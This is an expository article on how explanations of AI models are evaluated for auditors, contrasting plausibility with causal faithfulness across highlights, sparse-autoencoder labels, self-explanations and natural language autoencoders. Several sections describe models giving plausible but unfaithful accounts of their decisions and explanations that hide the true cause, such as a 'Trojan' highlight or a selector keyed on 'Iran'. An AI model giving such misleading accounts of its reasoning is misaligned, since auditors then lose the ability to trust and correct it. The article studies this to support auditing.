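# Plausibility and causal faithfulness in explanations of AI models audited by people

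## What makes an explanation convincing and what makes it faithful

AI models compute their outputs from very large numbers of learned parameters, and nobody can read the reasons for an output directly off those parameters. Explanation methods are meant to supply those reasons. An explanation is any output that a person receives as an account of why a model behaved as it did, such as a few highlighted words or a paragraph of reasons written by the model itself. Subhash, Chen and colleagues (2022) noted in *What Makes a Good Explanation?* that regulators see explanations as a way to check algorithms for safety and fairness. The auditor is the person, or sometimes the AI agent, who does this checking and must report what drives the model's behaviour.

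In *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, an opinion paper about models that process language, Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) complained that researchers kept conflating two qualities of explanations, and defined each separately. Plausibility is how convincing an explanation is to people. Faithfulness is how accurately it reflects the process behind the model's prediction or, in causal terms, what made the model behave that way. A method can easily produce explanations that are plausible but not faithful. For example, if developers train a text generator on explanations that people wrote and attach it to a classifier, the generator learns to produce the sort of reason a person would give, but nothing in its training ties that reason to the classifier's computation. Jacovi and Goldberg worried most about a judge who sees a prediction that a defendant will reoffend and mistakes a sensible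 explanation of it for the model's real reasoning.

An auditor needs an explanation to be faithful, but reading it shows only whether it is plausible. Jacovi and Goldberg argue that people cannot judge faithfulness by inspection, because anyone who understood the model well enough to do so would not need the explanation. Explanations that help users make better decisions are not necessarily faithful either. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a system that highlights random content words when its answer is right and random punctuation when its answer is wrong. Users soon learn to trust the answers that come with highlighted content words, and their decisions improve, although every highlight misstates what the model relied on.

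A reader's approval therefore can't show that an explanation is faithful. The evidence usually comes from an intervention, in which researchers change the model's input or internal state and check whether its behaviour changes as the explanation predicts. Jacovi and Goldberg also argue for measuring faithfulness by degree instead of judging an explanation simply faithful or unfaithful. An explanation is shorter than the process it describes, so it always leaves something out, and a critic who looks hard enough can always find an input on which it fails.

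### Four kinds of explanation

The simplest kind of explanation highlights words. For example, when a classifier labels a film review positive, the method colours the words that supposedly mattered most.

Labels on internal features need more background. As a language model processes text, each of its layers represents each position in the text by a long list of numbers, the activation. A single number in that list rarely stands for one recognisable thing. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a second network that rewrites the activation as a combination of a few directions, called features, drawn from a large learned set. In the standard form that Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) give in their survey *Understanding AI from the Inside*, training minimises

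‖h − ĥ‖² + λ‖z‖₁

where h is the activation, ĥ is its reconstruction from the features, and z lists how strongly each feature is active. The first term penalises a poor reconstruction and the second penalises heavy use of features, with λ setting the exchange rate. Nothing in the formula refers to human concepts. A trained SAE delivers numbered directions, sometimes millions of them, and someone still has to work out what each one responds to.

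Language models now do most of that labelling. The pipeline in *Building Auditable AI Text Detectors with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026), for instance, collects snippets on which a feature is strongly, weakly or not at all active, marks the words that activate it, and prompts a language model for a description of at most 20 words. Anthropic reported labels such as "Golden Gate Bridge" and "transit infrastructure" for features of its 2024 model Claude 3.0 Sonnet. In *When the Coffee Feature Activates on Coffins*, Ronge, Maier and Eberhardt (2026) point out that such labels are based only on the text that activates a feature, not on how the feature affects the model's output.

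A written description puts the content of an activation into prose without using a dictionary of features. Patchscopes, one method that Barez and colleagues describe, inserts an activation into a new prompt made of repeated items, such as "cat → cat". The model then continues the pattern by putting the activation into words. Natural language autoencoders train one model to write the description and a second to rebuild the activation from it.

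Finally, a model can explain its own decisions. Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, gave GPT-5.2 a traffic dilemma in which staying on course would kill four men and swerving would kill four women. The model stayed on course and cited a principle of "not taking active measures", since the numbers were equal. This reason is plausible, but when the sexes were swapped, the model swerved into the men, contradicting the principle it had cited.

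### Scoring plausibility

Highlighted words are usually scored by their overlap with words that people marked. DeYoung, Jain and colleagues (2019) built the benchmark *ERASER* from seven datasets with such marks, including film reviews. One of its measures, intersection over union, divides the number of words in both highlights by the number in either, and counts a match above 0.5. Another, token F1, combines the share of the method's words that people also marked with the share of people's words that the method found. If a method gives every word a graded score, the benchmark measures whether the marked words rank near the top. People agree fairly well on which words to mark (Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, was 0.71 on the film reviews), so their marks are a stable standard for comparison.

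*Re-Examining Human Annotations for Interpretable NLP* (2022) reports that the instructions for one of the datasets in ERASER told crowdworkers to highlight words that justify the correct answer. These highlights, used as the target for explanations, record why a person would give that answer, which may have little to do with why a model gives it.

Wang and Wang (2022), in *A Unified Study of Machine Learning Explanation Evaluation Metrics*, showed that a faithful explanation can fail a test of plausibility. They used a linear model that recognises handwritten digits, in which weight times pixel value gives each pixel's exact contribution. They then altered the weights so that the top left corner pixel contributed most to every class. Accuracy stayed at 79.51% because every class gained the same amount. The score on the Pointing Game, which measures how often the highest-rated pixel falls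 inside a box around the digit, fell from 100% to 0%, even though the explanations were exactly right about both models. Wang and Wang attribute the mismatch between the explanation and the box to the model, and think the purpose of explanations is to find such mismatches.

Feature labels have no human annotations to be compared against, so researchers use ratings instead. In *Expander Sparse Autoencoders* (2026), two language models rated, on a scale from 1 to 5, how clearly 15 passages that strongly activated a feature shared a theme. Their ratings correlated at 0.74, which suggests the scale is a usable measure of how coherent a feature looks, but it doesn't measure whether the feature affects the model's behavior.

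A tougher test asks the judge to predict when a feature is active. The label score in *Does higher interpretability imply better utility?* (2025) is the share of unseen passages for which a language model, given only the label, correctly says whether the feature is active. *C²R* (2026) used 15 passages to write each label and 15 new ones to test it. Its judge, GPT-5-mini, matched human annotators 97.3% of the time, with a correlation of 0.74. This kind of test goes beyond plausibility because it catches labels that merely sound good. But it tests only whether a label predicts when a feature is active, and it can miss errors even there. *DECODE* (2026) describes features that seem to track a concept but fail to activate on arbitrary exceptions, where another feature activates instead, and warns that checking one feature at a time misses the problem.

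### Scoring faithfulness by deletion

DeYoung and colleagues proposed two deletion tests for highlights. Here m(x) is the probability the model assigns to its predicted class given the full text x, and r is the highlighted words.

comprehensiveness = m(x) − m(x without r)

sufficiency = m(x) − m(r alone)

Comprehensiveness measures how much the probability of the model's prediction falls when the highlighted words are removed, so a higher value is better. Sufficiency measures how much it falls when only the highlighted words are kept, so a lower value is better, despite the name.

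Overlap with human-marked evidence and deletion tests can point to different words. In an invented example, a classifier gives a film review a 0.92 probability of being positive, and readers who marked the evidence all chose "superb". Deleting "superb" lowers the probability to 0.90, while deleting the film studio's name lowers it to 0.40.

| Highlighted word | Match with readers' marks | Probability after deletion | Comprehensiveness |
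|---|---|---|---|
| "superb" | full | 0.90 | 0.02 |
| the studio's name | none | 0.40 | 0.52 |

An auditor who saw only the first highlight would probably approve the classifier. The second highlight looks like a mistake in the explanation, but it shows that the classifier has learned to favour a studio.

This split was milder on real data. DeYoung and colleagues studied a classifier built on the older language model BERT, using ERASER's film reviews. They compared attention weights (how much the network draws on each word when it combines them) with LIME, which fits a simple model to the classifier's answers on altered copies of the text. Attention agreed better with people, at 0.417, against 0.280 for LIME and 0.259 for random scores. LIME had higher comprehensiveness, at 0.187 against 0.129. On a dataset of short sentence pairs, however, LIME beat attention on both measures.

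Deletion scores also need care because they treat words as if each contributed independently, an assumption Jacovi and Goldberg decline to endorse. If the invented review also contained "wonderful" and "a triumph", the 0.02 for "superb" might mean only that the other praise makes up for its absence. The tester also has to choose what replaces a deleted item, since the model must receive some input in its place. Subhash and colleagues include this choice in their notation as an explicit reference value. Wang and Wang found that masking random pixels hurt an image classifier faster than masking the pixels picked by Grad-CAM, a well-known method. The test would therefore rate random highlights as the better explanation, though nobody believes they are. Perhaps scattered holes damage a picture more than one solid patch does.

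### Scoring faithfulness inside the model

Feature labels and written descriptions make claims about internal states, so the intervention moves inside the network. Ablation switches a component off, for instance by setting its activation to zero or to its average. Activation replacement, or patching, puts in the activation that the same component had on a different input and checks whether the output follows. Barez and colleagues express the results as two scores that resemble the pair for deleted words:

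necessity = 1 − (performance with the component replaced ÷ original performance)

sufficiency = performance with everything else replaced ÷ original performance

Here, unlike in ERASER, a high sufficiency is good. If the film classifier had a feature for the studio, and switching it off lowered the probability from 0.92 to 0.40, the feature's necessity would be 1 − 0.40/0.92, or about 0.57. Barez and colleagues recommend comparing such a figure with the figures for random components of the same size, and checking that unrelated behaviour stays intact. Redundancy complicates this measure too, because networks often have several routes to the same output and a component can matter without being strictly necessary.

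Researchers can also test a feature's label by turning the feature up. When Anthropic set the "transit infrastructure" feature to five times its maximum and asked for the best way to a nearby grocery store, Claude's answer changed from "Walk" to "Walk across the bridge". This is decent evidence that the label describes something the model uses. Ronge and colleagues also steered Llama 3.1 successfully with public SAEs, but the results depended heavily on the layer, the steering strength and the context. A failed steering test may therefore be due to poor settings as much as to a wrong label.

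### Scoring faithfulness by prediction

A model's explanation of itself often doesn't identify a word to delete or a component to switch off, so researchers test how well it helps a reader predict what the model would do on changed inputs. This measure is called counterfactual simulatability. Chen, Zhong and colleagues (2023), in *Do Models Explain Themselves?*, illustrate it with a model that answers yes to whether eagles can fly, because "all birds can fly". A reader would then expect the model to answer yes for penguins, and the experimenter checks by asking it. Precision is the share of such predictions that match the model's answers. Generality is one minus the average similarity of the changed questions, so it is higher for explanations that apply beyond near-copies of the original question. *Counterfactual Simulatability of LLM Explanations for Generation Tasks* (2025) later adapted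 the idea to open-ended writing, where the reader predicts a range of possible outputs and the experimenter checks whether the actual output falls within it.

GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, the models of that time, reached a precision of about 80% on yes/no questions, which is modest because random guessing would get half of them right. Precision also did not correlate with how plausible people found the explanations. GPT-4 answered that a bacon sandwich would be hard to find in Casablanca because pork is uncommon there for religious reasons, but then answered that pork belly would not be hard to find.

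Precision alone does not measure how much an explanation contributed, because a reader might have guessed right without it. Mayne and colleagues have predictor models guess twice, with and without the explanation, and divide the gain in accuracy by the largest gain possible. If accuracy rises from 70% to 79%, the normalised gain is 9/30, or 30%. Across 18 recent models and 7,000 pairs of questions, every model's self-explanations improved accuracy, with normalised gains between 11% and 37%. Roughly 5 to 15% of explanations, depending on the model, led all five predictors to the wrong answer.

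These figures do not transfer easily between studies. Hong and Roth (2026), in *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?*, ran a similar comparison with human readers and with language models as judges. The size of the benefit depended strongly on how they altered the questions, and it also depended on the judge. Explanations raised a weaker judge's accuracy by about 0.30 on average and a stronger judge's by only about 0.15, largely because the stronger judge already guessed well without them.

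Prediction is also an imperfect test of whether an explanation is faithful. Chen and colleagues note that a model's raw weights would be a perfectly faithful account of it, but a person could not use them to predict its behaviour, so the test partly measures readability. An unfaithful explanation can also pass the test. Suppose the film classifier could explain itself and attributed its high score to the director's style, when the real cause was the studio's name. If that director works for only one studio, the explanation would predict the classifier's behaviour on real reviews very well. The auditor would discover the error only by deleting the studio's name and leaving the director's in place.

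## Arguments about whether the two aims must conflict

An explanation can be both plausible and faithful. If a classifier labels a film review positive because of the word "superb", highlighting that word seems plausible to a reader and passes a deletion test. Researchers disagree about how often such explanations exist and whether developers should aim for plausibility at all.

### Models that reason unlike people

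Models can reach correct answers in ways that no person would. *A Theoretical Framework for AI Models Explainability with Application in Biomedicine* (Rizzo, Veneri and colleagues, 2022) describes a network that distinguishes photographs of zebras from photographs of salmon. It might use stripes and gills, or savanna and river, and either would work. If it uses the scenery, a faithful explanation highlights grass, and a reader who expected stripes will probably conclude that the explanation is faulty.

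Jin, Li and Hamarneh (2023), in *Why is plausibility surprisingly problematic as an XAI criterion?*, criticize the habit, carried over from ordinary machine learning, of judging explanations by whether people agree with them. Classifiers learn from labels that people supply, so agreement with people is a reasonable test of a classifier. An explanation method's job is instead to let people see something otherwise hidden, and Jin and colleagues compare it to a microscope or an MRI scanner.

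This argument applies only when the model reasons differently from people, and developers have some control over that. Jin and colleagues separate two ways of raising a plausibility score. Developers can keep the explanation method fixed and train the model until its explanations resemble people's. The model may then learn features closer to the ones people use, which would improve the model itself. Developers can also keep the model fixed and pick the explanation method that scores highest, which leaves the model's reasoning unchanged. A low plausibility score may therefore mean either that the explanation is poor or that the model is strange, like the digit recogniser that Wang and Wang altered to rely on a corner pixel.

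### A ceiling on the two scores together

Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Aligning Faithful Interpretations with their Social Attribution*, illustrate the conflict with an invented film review: "Interesting movie about the history of Iran, only disappointed that it's so short." A classifier wrongly labels the review negative, mainly because it has learned to associate "Iran" with negative reviews. Replacing "Iran" with "Hawaii" would turn the prediction positive. A person looking for evidence of a negative review would mark "disappointed". If an explanation can highlight only one word, it cannot show both the word the person would mark and the word that mainly caused the prediction.

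A simple bound illustrates the general case. Suppose that people mark k words in a text, that k words drive the model, and that the two sets share o words. A highlight also contains k words. Its plausibility is the share of its words that people marked, and its faithfulness is the share that drive the model. When the two are added, a highlighted word counts once if it belongs to one set and twice if it belongs to both. The highlight has k words and at most o of them can count twice, so

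plausibility + faithfulness ≤ (k + o)/k = 1 + o/k

With k = 5 and o = 2, the limit is 1.4. Several highlights reach it, and they differ only in how they divide the total.

| Shared words shown | Words only people marked | Words only the model used | Plausibility | Faithfulness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 3 | 0 | 1.0 | 0.4 |
| 2 | 1 | 2 | 0.6 | 0.8 |
| 2 | 0 | 3 | 0.4 | 1.0 |

The limit is 2 when the two sets coincide, in which case the aims do not conflict. It falls to 1 when the sets share nothing, and a perfectly faithful highlight then scores zero for plausibility. The conflict is therefore worst where an audit matters most, because auditors are looking for models that rely on words no sensible person would mark.

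Many explanations are probably far from the point where plausibility and faithfulness have to be traded off. For example, five words picked at random from a 100-word review would score about 0.05 on each measure. A better method can improve both scores, so a positive correlation between them among mediocre methods would not rule out a trade-off among the best ones.

The bound assumes that the words driving the model count equally and that their effects add up. Suppose the two sets share no words, and one of the five driving words accounts for 90% of the effect. A highlight made of that word and four words that people marked would score 0.8 for plausibility and, measured by its share of the effect, 0.9 for faithfulness. The scores sum to 1.7, far above the limit of 1. Words also interact, so their effects may not add up. Subhash and colleagues warn that scores for single words misdescribe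 a group of words that matters only in combination, as "not" and "bad" might. The cause may also lie outside the text. Herrewijnen, Muscato and colleagues (2026), in *From Plausible to Actionable*, point out that a language model may keep predicting a sentiment after an experimenter has removed every word that expresses one, because it can rely on its internal knowledge.

The bound also depends on limiting the highlight to k words. In the example above, eight words would cover every word that people marked and every word that drove the model's output. Part of the conflict therefore depends on how long a highlight readers will accept.

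### Explanations too long to read

Subhash and colleagues describe a tension between an explanation's faithfulness and its complexity, meaning the mental effort needed to understand it. The tension disappears for a model small enough to read, such as a linear regression with a few terms, because the model is its own explanation. For a larger model, an explanation becomes harder to follow as it comes closer to reproducing the whole computation.

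LIME builds this trade into the way it fits its simple model. It minimises

L(E) + λΩ(E)

where L(E) measures how badly the simple model E imitates the real one near the input in question, and Ω(E) measures how complex E is, for example by counting its non-zero weights. The number λ sets how much accuracy the method will give up for simplicity. The objective for training a sparse autoencoder has the same form.

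Several approaches can ease the tension. LIME explains one prediction at a time, and a simple account can be accurate about a single prediction even when no simple account of the whole model exists. Developers can penalise complexity when they train the model, and designers can build interfaces that push users to engage with a longer explanation. Subhash and colleagues also describe a measure called effective complexity, the smallest number of features that keeps the expected error below a chosen tolerance. An auditor could use it to check whether a short explanation is possible. A short highlight can be faithful if four words meet the tolerance, but it leaves out most of what mattered if 400 are needed.

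How much an explanation should leave out depends on what the reader needs it for. In one of their examples, a patient wants a short list of changes that would lower the risk of heart trouble, and every item on it has to work. In another, a scientist studying a model of protein interactions will read a much longer list and can discard false leads, but doesn't want to miss a real one. An auditor looking for hidden causes is more like the scientist, and should accept more complexity than an ordinary user would.

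The argument about brevity is weaker than the one about alien reasoning, because a short explanation can still be true. If ten words affected a model's output and a highlight shows three of them, the highlight is accurate but incomplete. It misleads a reader who assumes that the other words had no effect.

### Faithful explanations that readers misread

Jacovi and Goldberg studied that kind of mistake in systems with two parts. A selector picks some words from the text, and a predictor sees only those words and gives the answer:

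prediction = predictor(words chosen by the selector)

Researchers had called such highlights faithful because the highlighted words were provably the predictor's only input. Jacovi and Goldberg agree that the predictor receives no other input, but they describe two ways the highlights can mislead a reader.

In the first, which Jacovi and Goldberg call a Trojan explanation, the highlight carries information in a form the reader doesn't expect. For example, the selector could classify a review itself, then highlight words near the beginning if the review is positive and near the end if it is negative. The predictor would only need the position of the highlighted words. Jacovi and Goldberg tested whether this was possible in real systems by training a separate classifier on the pattern of highlighting without the words. On IMDB film reviews, it recovered one system's decisions about 69% of the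 time, compared with 50% for guessing. For a newer system, FRESH, the figure was only 54%. They note that nothing prevented the predictors from using the pattern, but that this does not prove they did. The text of a natural language autoencoder raises a similar worry, since it might identify an activation without describing it.

The second failure is the dominant selector. Suppose that developers train the selector to imitate human highlights. It classifies the earlier review about Iran as negative because of the word "Iran", then passes "disappointed" to the predictor, which outputs "negative". The highlight correctly shows what the predictor received, but the selector had already made the decision based on "Iran". Training for plausibility helps hide this cause, because people avoid citing a country's name as evidence against a film and the selector learns to do the same.

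Jacovi and Goldberg trace both failures to a mismatch between what the system does and what the reader thinks it does. People explain behaviour partly by causes and partly by intentions, and they attribute intentions to machines too. A reader may take a highlight for a summary, selected before the decision and sufficient for making it, or for evidence, selected afterwards to support the decision. The selector-and-predictor design does not guarantee that either reading is correct. Jacovi and Goldberg say an explanation has aligned faithfulness if it describes the causes accurately and the system also behaves as the reader assumes.

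Rizzo and colleagues make a related distinction between evidence, which is information taken from the model, and a person's interpretation of it. Attention weights, for instance, are actual values inside the network. The claim that they show how important each word was to the output is a hypothesis, and Rizzo and colleagues say that a good interpretation must be testable. On this view, an explanation can be based on true evidence and still be unfaithful.

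Jacovi and Goldberg propose changing the order so that the predictor makes its decision from the full text before the selector picks words. A final step verifies that the predictor gives the same answer when it sees only those words. Readers can then correctly treat the highlighted words as supporting evidence. The design also avoids a loss of accuracy that the older one often caused. For example, one selector-and-predictor system made 22% more errors on IMDB than a comparable classifier that read the whole text.

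They add a contrastive procedure, in which the user asks why the model chose one class instead of another. One model misclassified a business article about a flaw in Siemens phones as science and technology. It classified the article correctly without the title, but restoring any one of the title words "Siemens", "Cell" or "Users" brought the mistake back. This finding is useful to a developer, and nobody had to judge whether the words looked like good reasons.

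Verification has limits as an audit, however. In the review about Iran, "disappointed" would pass if the predictor also classified that word alone as negative, even though "Iran" drove the original decision. Jacovi and Goldberg claim only that the selected words support the prediction, not that they are all of the evidence. An auditor would still need to change "Iran" to see whether the prediction changes.

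Misreading is a separate problem from the conflict between plausibility and faithfulness, because an explanation could be both plausible and faithful and still fail if the reader misunderstands what it reports. Better design can prevent some misreadings, and so can telling readers plainly what a highlight guarantees.

### The case against using plausibility as a criterion

Jin and colleagues go further and recommend that developers stop using plausibility to evaluate or optimise explanation methods. This would be a large change, judging by a review they cite of 312 papers that introduced explanation methods between 2014 and 2020. Of the 181 papers that included some quantitative evaluation, 68 used plausibility, making it the most common of the review's twelve criteria.

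They assume that explanations are already reasonably faithful and ask what harm plausibility still does. They worry most about what they call misleading explanations, which are plausible explanations of wrong predictions. A doctor is more likely to accept an answer that comes with a convincing reason, which is dangerous when the answer is wrong.

According to one of their theorems, if the plausibility of explanations is unrelated to whether the model is right, a person working with the model cannot be more accurate than the better of the two alone. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a model is right 80% of the time and a doctor 70% of the time, and the doctor accepts 60% of the model's answers regardless of whether they are right. Their joint accuracy is 0.6 × 80% + 0.4 × 70%, or 76%, which can't exceed the larger of the two figures because it is an average of them. If the explanations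 instead led her to accept 90% of the right answers and 30% of the wrong ones, and she still got 70% of the remaining cases right, joint accuracy would rise to about 87%. Plausibility therefore helps the doctor only when it tracks correctness, and Jin and colleagues report correlations of only about 0.3 to 0.4 between the two for 16 methods that explained a model for grading brain tumours.

They also reanalysed a study in which 35 neurosurgeons each graded 25 brain scans with a model's help. The surgeons scored, from 0 to 10, how closely the region the explanation highlighted matched their own judgement. The average was 6.45 for the 649 decisions that agreed with the model and 3.82 for the 95 that did not. This is only weak evidence that plausible explanations win acceptance, because a surgeon who had already reached the same grade as the model would probably rate the highlighted region more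 generously. Jin and colleagues adjusted for how easy each scan was, but they acknowledge that the study could not distinguish accepting the model's answer from reaching the same answer independently.

Their comparison of the 16 methods has a similar weakness. Methods whose explanations were more plausible on average also produced misleading ones more often. This is partly true by definition, because an explanation must be highly plausible to count as misleading. The methods also differed in faithfulness, so the comparison does not show what would happen among equally faithful methods.

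Jin and colleagues also use a causal diagram to argue that plausibility cannot indicate faithfulness. The plausibility score depends on the explanation and on human knowledge, while the faithfulness score depends on the explanation and on the model. They conclude that, once the explanation is fixed, neither score gives any information about the other. However, the two scores can still rise and fall together across many explanations, because the explanation affects both. Measurements are needed to establish whether they do.

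A good argument remains against treating resemblance to human explanations as the goal. Jin and colleagues still see a use for plausibility as an intermediate measure. If a method's explanations looked plausible when the model was right and implausible when it was wrong or biased, a reader could use them to catch errors. They liken an explanation to a statistical test of the user's hypothesis, and nobody should design such a test to favour one answer.

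### The reply that an unread explanation is useless

Critics of plausibility have to explain how a faithful explanation helps if nobody can use it. *Position: Explainability Research Must Prioritize Foundations over Ad-hoc Methods* (2026) reports a survey of practitioners in which 38.2% could not fit explanations into their workflows and 44.1% struggled to communicate the outputs to decision-makers.

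Herrewijnen and colleagues take up this concern for language models' explanations of themselves. They want researchers to evaluate actionability, or how well an explanation helps people make informed decisions and act on them. The idea comes from *Interpretability Can Be Actionable* (Orgad, Barez and colleagues, 2026), which proposes judging research on models' internals by the interventions and decisions it makes possible. Herrewijnen and colleagues do not want actionability to replace faithfulness, because an unfaithful explanation "cannot be safely acted upon", but they note that a faithful one may be too technical to help anyone.

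Their paper is an opinion piece without experiments, and its arguments support different conclusions. It also proposes that people treat a model's explanations as arguments to weigh, without assuming that they report how the model reached its answer. A doctor could, for example, ask a model for the clinical evidence for and against a diagnosis. This makes sense because the doctor can check the arguments against the patient, and it hardly matters whether they caused the model's answer. But an auditor is examining a claim about the model itself, and a good argument for the model's decision would not show the auditor why the model made it.

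Herrewijnen and colleagues' other proposal, which suits an audit better, is to have a language model translate the output of a faithful but technical method into ordinary prose. The translation may omit things or include made-up causes, so they ask for safeguards such as a fixed output format and a verification step. They warn that in high-stakes settings, a fluent but unfaithful account may mislead people more than no explanation would.

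An explanation must be readable, but it does not have to match what the reader expected. Jin and colleagues give the example of a model that recognises a bee by the flower it sits on. A coloured patch over the flower leaves the viewer unsure what the model used. Adding text that describes the highlighted features makes this clear, although relying on the flower still looks wrong. For an auditor this is an ideal result, because the explanation is easy to understand and exposes a fault.

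Readers also differ in what they find convincing. Herrewijnen and colleagues note that technical vocabulary may persuade a layperson while a doctor spots the flawed reasoning. On subjective tasks such as judging hate speech, people may give different but equally valid reasons for the same decision, so a single set of human highlights is a poor standard for what a reader will accept.

### What approval is worth as evidence

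Even if plausibility is a bad target, a reader's approval might still count for something as evidence. How much depends on how often readers approve faithful explanations compared with unfaithful ones. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 30% of candidate explanations are faithful, and that readers approve 70% of those and 60% of the rest. Out of 100 candidates, readers approve 21 faithful explanations and 42 unfaithful ones. The probability that an approved explanation is faithful is

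21/(21 + 42) = 33%

Approval has raised the auditor's confidence that the explanation is faithful by only three percentage points. If the model reasons in ways that people find odd, approval could even be evidence against faithfulness. If readers approved only 50% of the faithful explanations and still 60% of the rest, the probability that an approved explanation is faithful would fall to 15/57, or 26%.

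Now suppose that the auditor also runs an intervention test, such as deleting the highlighted words, which passes 90% of faithful explanations and 10% of unfaithful ones. Of the 63 approved candidates, 18.9 faithful ones and 4.2 unfaithful ones pass on average, so the probability rises to

18.9/(18.9 + 4.2) = 82%

The test provides nearly all of the evidence that an explanation is faithful. Without counting any reader's approval, an explanation that passed the test would be faithful with probability 27/34, or 79%.

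The calculation assumes that the test's errors are independent of the reader's. But an unfaithful explanation may pass both checks. For example, an explanation that credits the director's style for the film classifier's output could do so if the test never separated the director from the studio. If the test passes 30% of the unfaithful explanations that readers have approved, instead of 10%, the probability that an explanation that passes both checks is faithful drops from 82% to 60%.

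## Control experiments that show which checks a wrong explanation can pass

A check is of little use if unfaithful explanations often pass it. To measure how often they pass, researchers need explanations they know are wrong, which they can make by breaking the link between the explanation and the model. For example, they can scramble the model's weights as a control, run the explanation method again and recompute the explanation's quality score. If the score hardly changes, it does not depend on what the model learned.

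### Image highlights from scrambled networks

Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) ran the best-known control of this kind in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*. A saliency map colours the pixels that supposedly mattered to an image classifier. In one test, they replaced the network's learned weights with random ones and compared the new maps with the old. In the other, they trained a network on randomly labelled images, so there was no real relation between picture and label to learn. A map that reflects what a network has learned should change a great deal in both cases.

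Plain gradients, which measure how much the output responds to each pixel, passed both tests, and so did Grad-CAM. Guided Backpropagation and Guided Grad-CAM failed. Adebayo and colleagues also ran an edge detector, which traces outlines and uses no model, and its pictures looked much like saliency maps. An outline of the object in a photograph looks like a sensible explanation whatever the network is doing, which helps explain why the failures had gone unnoticed.

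Later work made the results less clear-cut. *Is Task-Agnostic Explainable AI a Myth?* (2023) reported that numerical comparisons sometimes detected a change when the maps looked almost the same. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) found that the outcome depends on the images. Guided Backpropagation passed on pictures with several objects, only one of which determined the label. Passing is not conclusive either, since Grad-CAM passed here but did worse than random masking in Wang and Wang's deletion test. Researchers still use the control as a minimum requirement. *Disentangling Visual Transformers* (2025), for instance, randomised a new image model layer by layer and reported that its maps changed substantially.

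### Feature labels for untrained language models

Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) applied the same idea to sparse autoencoders (SAEs) in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*. They trained SAEs on Pythia, a family of open language models with between 70 million and 6.9 billion parameters, and on several randomised copies of each model. One copy had the model's weights from before training. For another, they drew every weight at random, matching the mean and variance of the trained weights. They randomised a third in the same way but kept the trained embeddings, the lists of numbers that represent words as they enter the model.

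They then sampled 100 features from each SAE, and Llama-3.1-70B wrote a label for each one. The same model, acting as judge, was given passages with certain words marked and used only the label to classify whether the marked words were the ones that activated the feature. The score is the probability that the judge ranks a correct marking above an incorrect one, so guessing gives 0.5.

On the largest model, the scores for the trained and randomised versions overlapped, though on the smallest models the randomised versions scored noticeably worse. To check that labels could fail this test, Heap and colleagues fed the trained model fresh random noise in place of each word's embedding, and the scores fell to near chance. Good label scores therefore require a consistent relation between words and activations, but not a model that has learned anything.

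The likely reason is that an untrained network still gives each word its own recognisable activation. An SAE can therefore pick out a feature that responds to one word, and a label naming that word will predict well when the feature activates. Heap and colleagues measured how widely each feature's activation was spread across words. The spread grew in later layers of the trained models, as expected if features became more abstract, but in the randomised models the features stayed tied to one or a few words.

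Heap and colleagues' result means that an auditor cannot infer from a good average score that an SAE has found anything the model learned. The labels in this experiment were not wrong about the features, and the researchers accept that an SAE may faithfully describe the simple processing that a random network performs. They recommend routinely reporting scores for a randomised model as a baseline.

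The problem may be worse for language than for other data. Heap and colleagues cite earlier work in which SAEs extracted much more meaningful structure from trained chess models than from random ones. They suggest that text already has a structure that suits SAEs because most concepts in it appear rarely, whereas a useful chess concept, such as a knight fork, need not be rare.

### How a natural language autoencoder works

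A written description of an activation is harder to check than a label because it makes many claims at once. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni et al., 2026) presents Anthropic's method for producing such descriptions, the natural language autoencoder (NLA). Anthropic had already used the method in auditing Claude Opus 4.6 before the model's release. An NLA contains two language models, which both start as copies of the model under study.

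1. The target model reads some text, and the researcher takes its activation h at one position and one layer, usually about two-thirds of the way through the network.
2. The verbaliser receives a fixed prompt that asks for a description of an activation. In one place in the prompt, h takes the place of a word's embedding, so the activation enters the verbaliser as if it were a word. The verbaliser then writes a description, z, of a few short paragraphs.
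3. The reconstructor, a copy of the target model cut off after the layer that h came from, reads z and nothing else. A learned linear transformation turns its last activation into a guess, ĥ, at the original.

The training objective is the reconstruction loss, the average of ‖h − ĥ‖² over many activations. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues report it as the fraction of variance explained (FVE):

FVE = 1 − (average of ‖h − ĥ‖²) / (average of ‖h − h̄‖²)

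where h̄ is the mean activation. An FVE of 0 means that the reconstructor does no better than someone who always guesses the mean, and an FVE of 1 means perfect reconstruction. If guessing the mean gives an average error of 0.50 and the reconstructor's average error is 0.15, the FVE is 0.7.

The reconstructor learns by ordinary regression to predict activations from descriptions. The verbaliser is trained by reinforcement learning to produce descriptions from which the reconstructor can closely predict the activation h. This objective rewards any text the reconstructor can decode, including unreadable or false text.

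Readability comes from two additions. The first is a warm start, which is needed because an untrained verbaliser has never received an activation in place of a word and produces nonsense. Claude Opus 4.5 reads snippets of text and describes what a language model would be "thinking about" at the end of each. The verbaliser and the reconstructor then train on these summaries, paired with the target model's activations. Claude is given only the text, so its summaries are guesses about what the activations contain. After the warm start, the FVE is typically 0.3 to 0.4.

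The other addition is a penalty during reinforcement learning that keeps the verbaliser close to the way it wrote after the warm start. Leaving out a rescaling of the error, the verbaliser maximises

−‖h − ĥ‖² − β · KL(current verbaliser ‖ verbaliser after the warm start)

where the KL divergence measures how far the verbaliser's probabilities for the next word have moved, and β sets the strength of the penalty. In early experiments without a warm start, some runs ended in garbled text although the FVE kept rising. Anthropic's finished NLAs reached an FVE of 0.6 to 0.8 and still wrote readable English, though the quality of the writing declined steadily during training.

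### False claims and edited descriptions

Anthropic's researchers had Claude Haiku 4.5 split the descriptions into separate claims and compare each claim with the text the target model had been reading. A substantial share of the claims were false, and that share stayed roughly flat throughout training. Claims about the theme of a text were true more often than claims about details. For a passage about Korean historical records, for example, the NLA named a chronicle that the passage never mentioned. A claim was also more likely to be true if it appeared in the descriptions of several neighbouring positions.

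They then deleted claims one at a time and measured how much worse the reconstruction became. If false claims contributed nothing, an auditor could use this test to identify them. On average, deleting a true claim worsened the reconstruction more than deleting a false one, and deleting a false claim related to the text worsened it more than deleting an unrelated one. But the results were noisy for individual texts, and Fraser-Taliente and colleagues call the reconstructor only a weak check on any single claim.

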